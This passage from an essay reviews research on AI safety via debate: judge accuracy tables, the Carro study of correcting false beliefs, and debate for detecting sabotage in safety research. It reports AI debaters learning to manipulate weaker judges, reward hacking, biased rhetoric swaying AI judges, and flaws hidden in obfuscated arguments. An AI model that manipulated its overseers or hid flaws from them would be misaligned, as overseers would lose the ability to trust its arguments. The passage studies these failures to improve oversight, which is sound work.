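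Others doubt that the world would accept any such limits in time. In August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI could be catastrophic. gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, records Yudkowsky saying that current human institutions, or anything close to them, cannot align superhuman AI. Irving signalled strong disagreement. Some institution would have to enforce a cap on what AI may do, so whether a cap would work depends on who is right in this dispute as well as on the mathematics.

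### Experiments with short debates

Few experiments come close to testing recursive debate. Ought's unfinished trees about album reviews had an honest and a malicious expert at every level, but most later studies used a few rounds of argument about a single question. Their results are mixed, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates about a story didn't make judges more accurate when the judges lacked full access to the text. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that when debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that making the debaters more persuasive improved judges' accuracy in this situation.

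When the judge can't see the source text, debate has an obvious advantage because the debaters can quote evidence from it. When Kenton and colleagues removed this advantage in 2024, judges who read a debate didn't consistently do better than judges who answered the question without one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that gains over consultancy were also smaller in subjects such as mathematics and coding, though it takes a more favorable view of debate where answers can be checked.

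Carro and colleagues studied whether debate can correct mistaken beliefs. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic airliners. They had about half the human judges start with a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

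| Judges and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate, tested on a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| People, debate with a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

People improved by 16 points after reading a debate, but they began below the 50% they would have scored by guessing. With 507 people across five experiments, a score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. The improvement on related questions could easily be due to chance, although Carro and colleagues describe the benefit as carrying over. People did best with a weighted vote.

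Discussion among judges can also make matters worse. When panels of similar AI judges discussed their verdicts, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. This happened even when the judge who was right had been more confident. In more diverse panels, the pattern reversed.

Debaters can also learn to exploit their judge. Carro and colleagues cite work by Wells and colleagues in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge raised accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to manipulate that judge. Kenton and colleagues, however, found in 2026 that debate training reduced reward hacking compared with standard training on an AI judge's verdicts. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether deliberately biased rhetoric gives one side an advantage. It kept only debates in which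 the rhetoric had already shifted an AI judge, so it can reveal a weakness but not how often debaters would exploit it in ordinary debates.

*Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, November 2026) compared debate with a simpler way of splitting up the work. The task, finding sabotage in AI safety research, was close to real oversight. Debate did little or no better than a lone judge. Having many agents each investigate one narrow possibility worked slightly better, but the difference was within the range of chance.

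We can learn little about obfuscated arguments from these results, because a debater with 300 words has little room to hide a flaw that neither side can locate. Irving thinks that experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect the problem, and he wants larger human trials and collections of questions designed to provoke it. Prover-estimator debate also needs its own test, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to build its rules into language model training.
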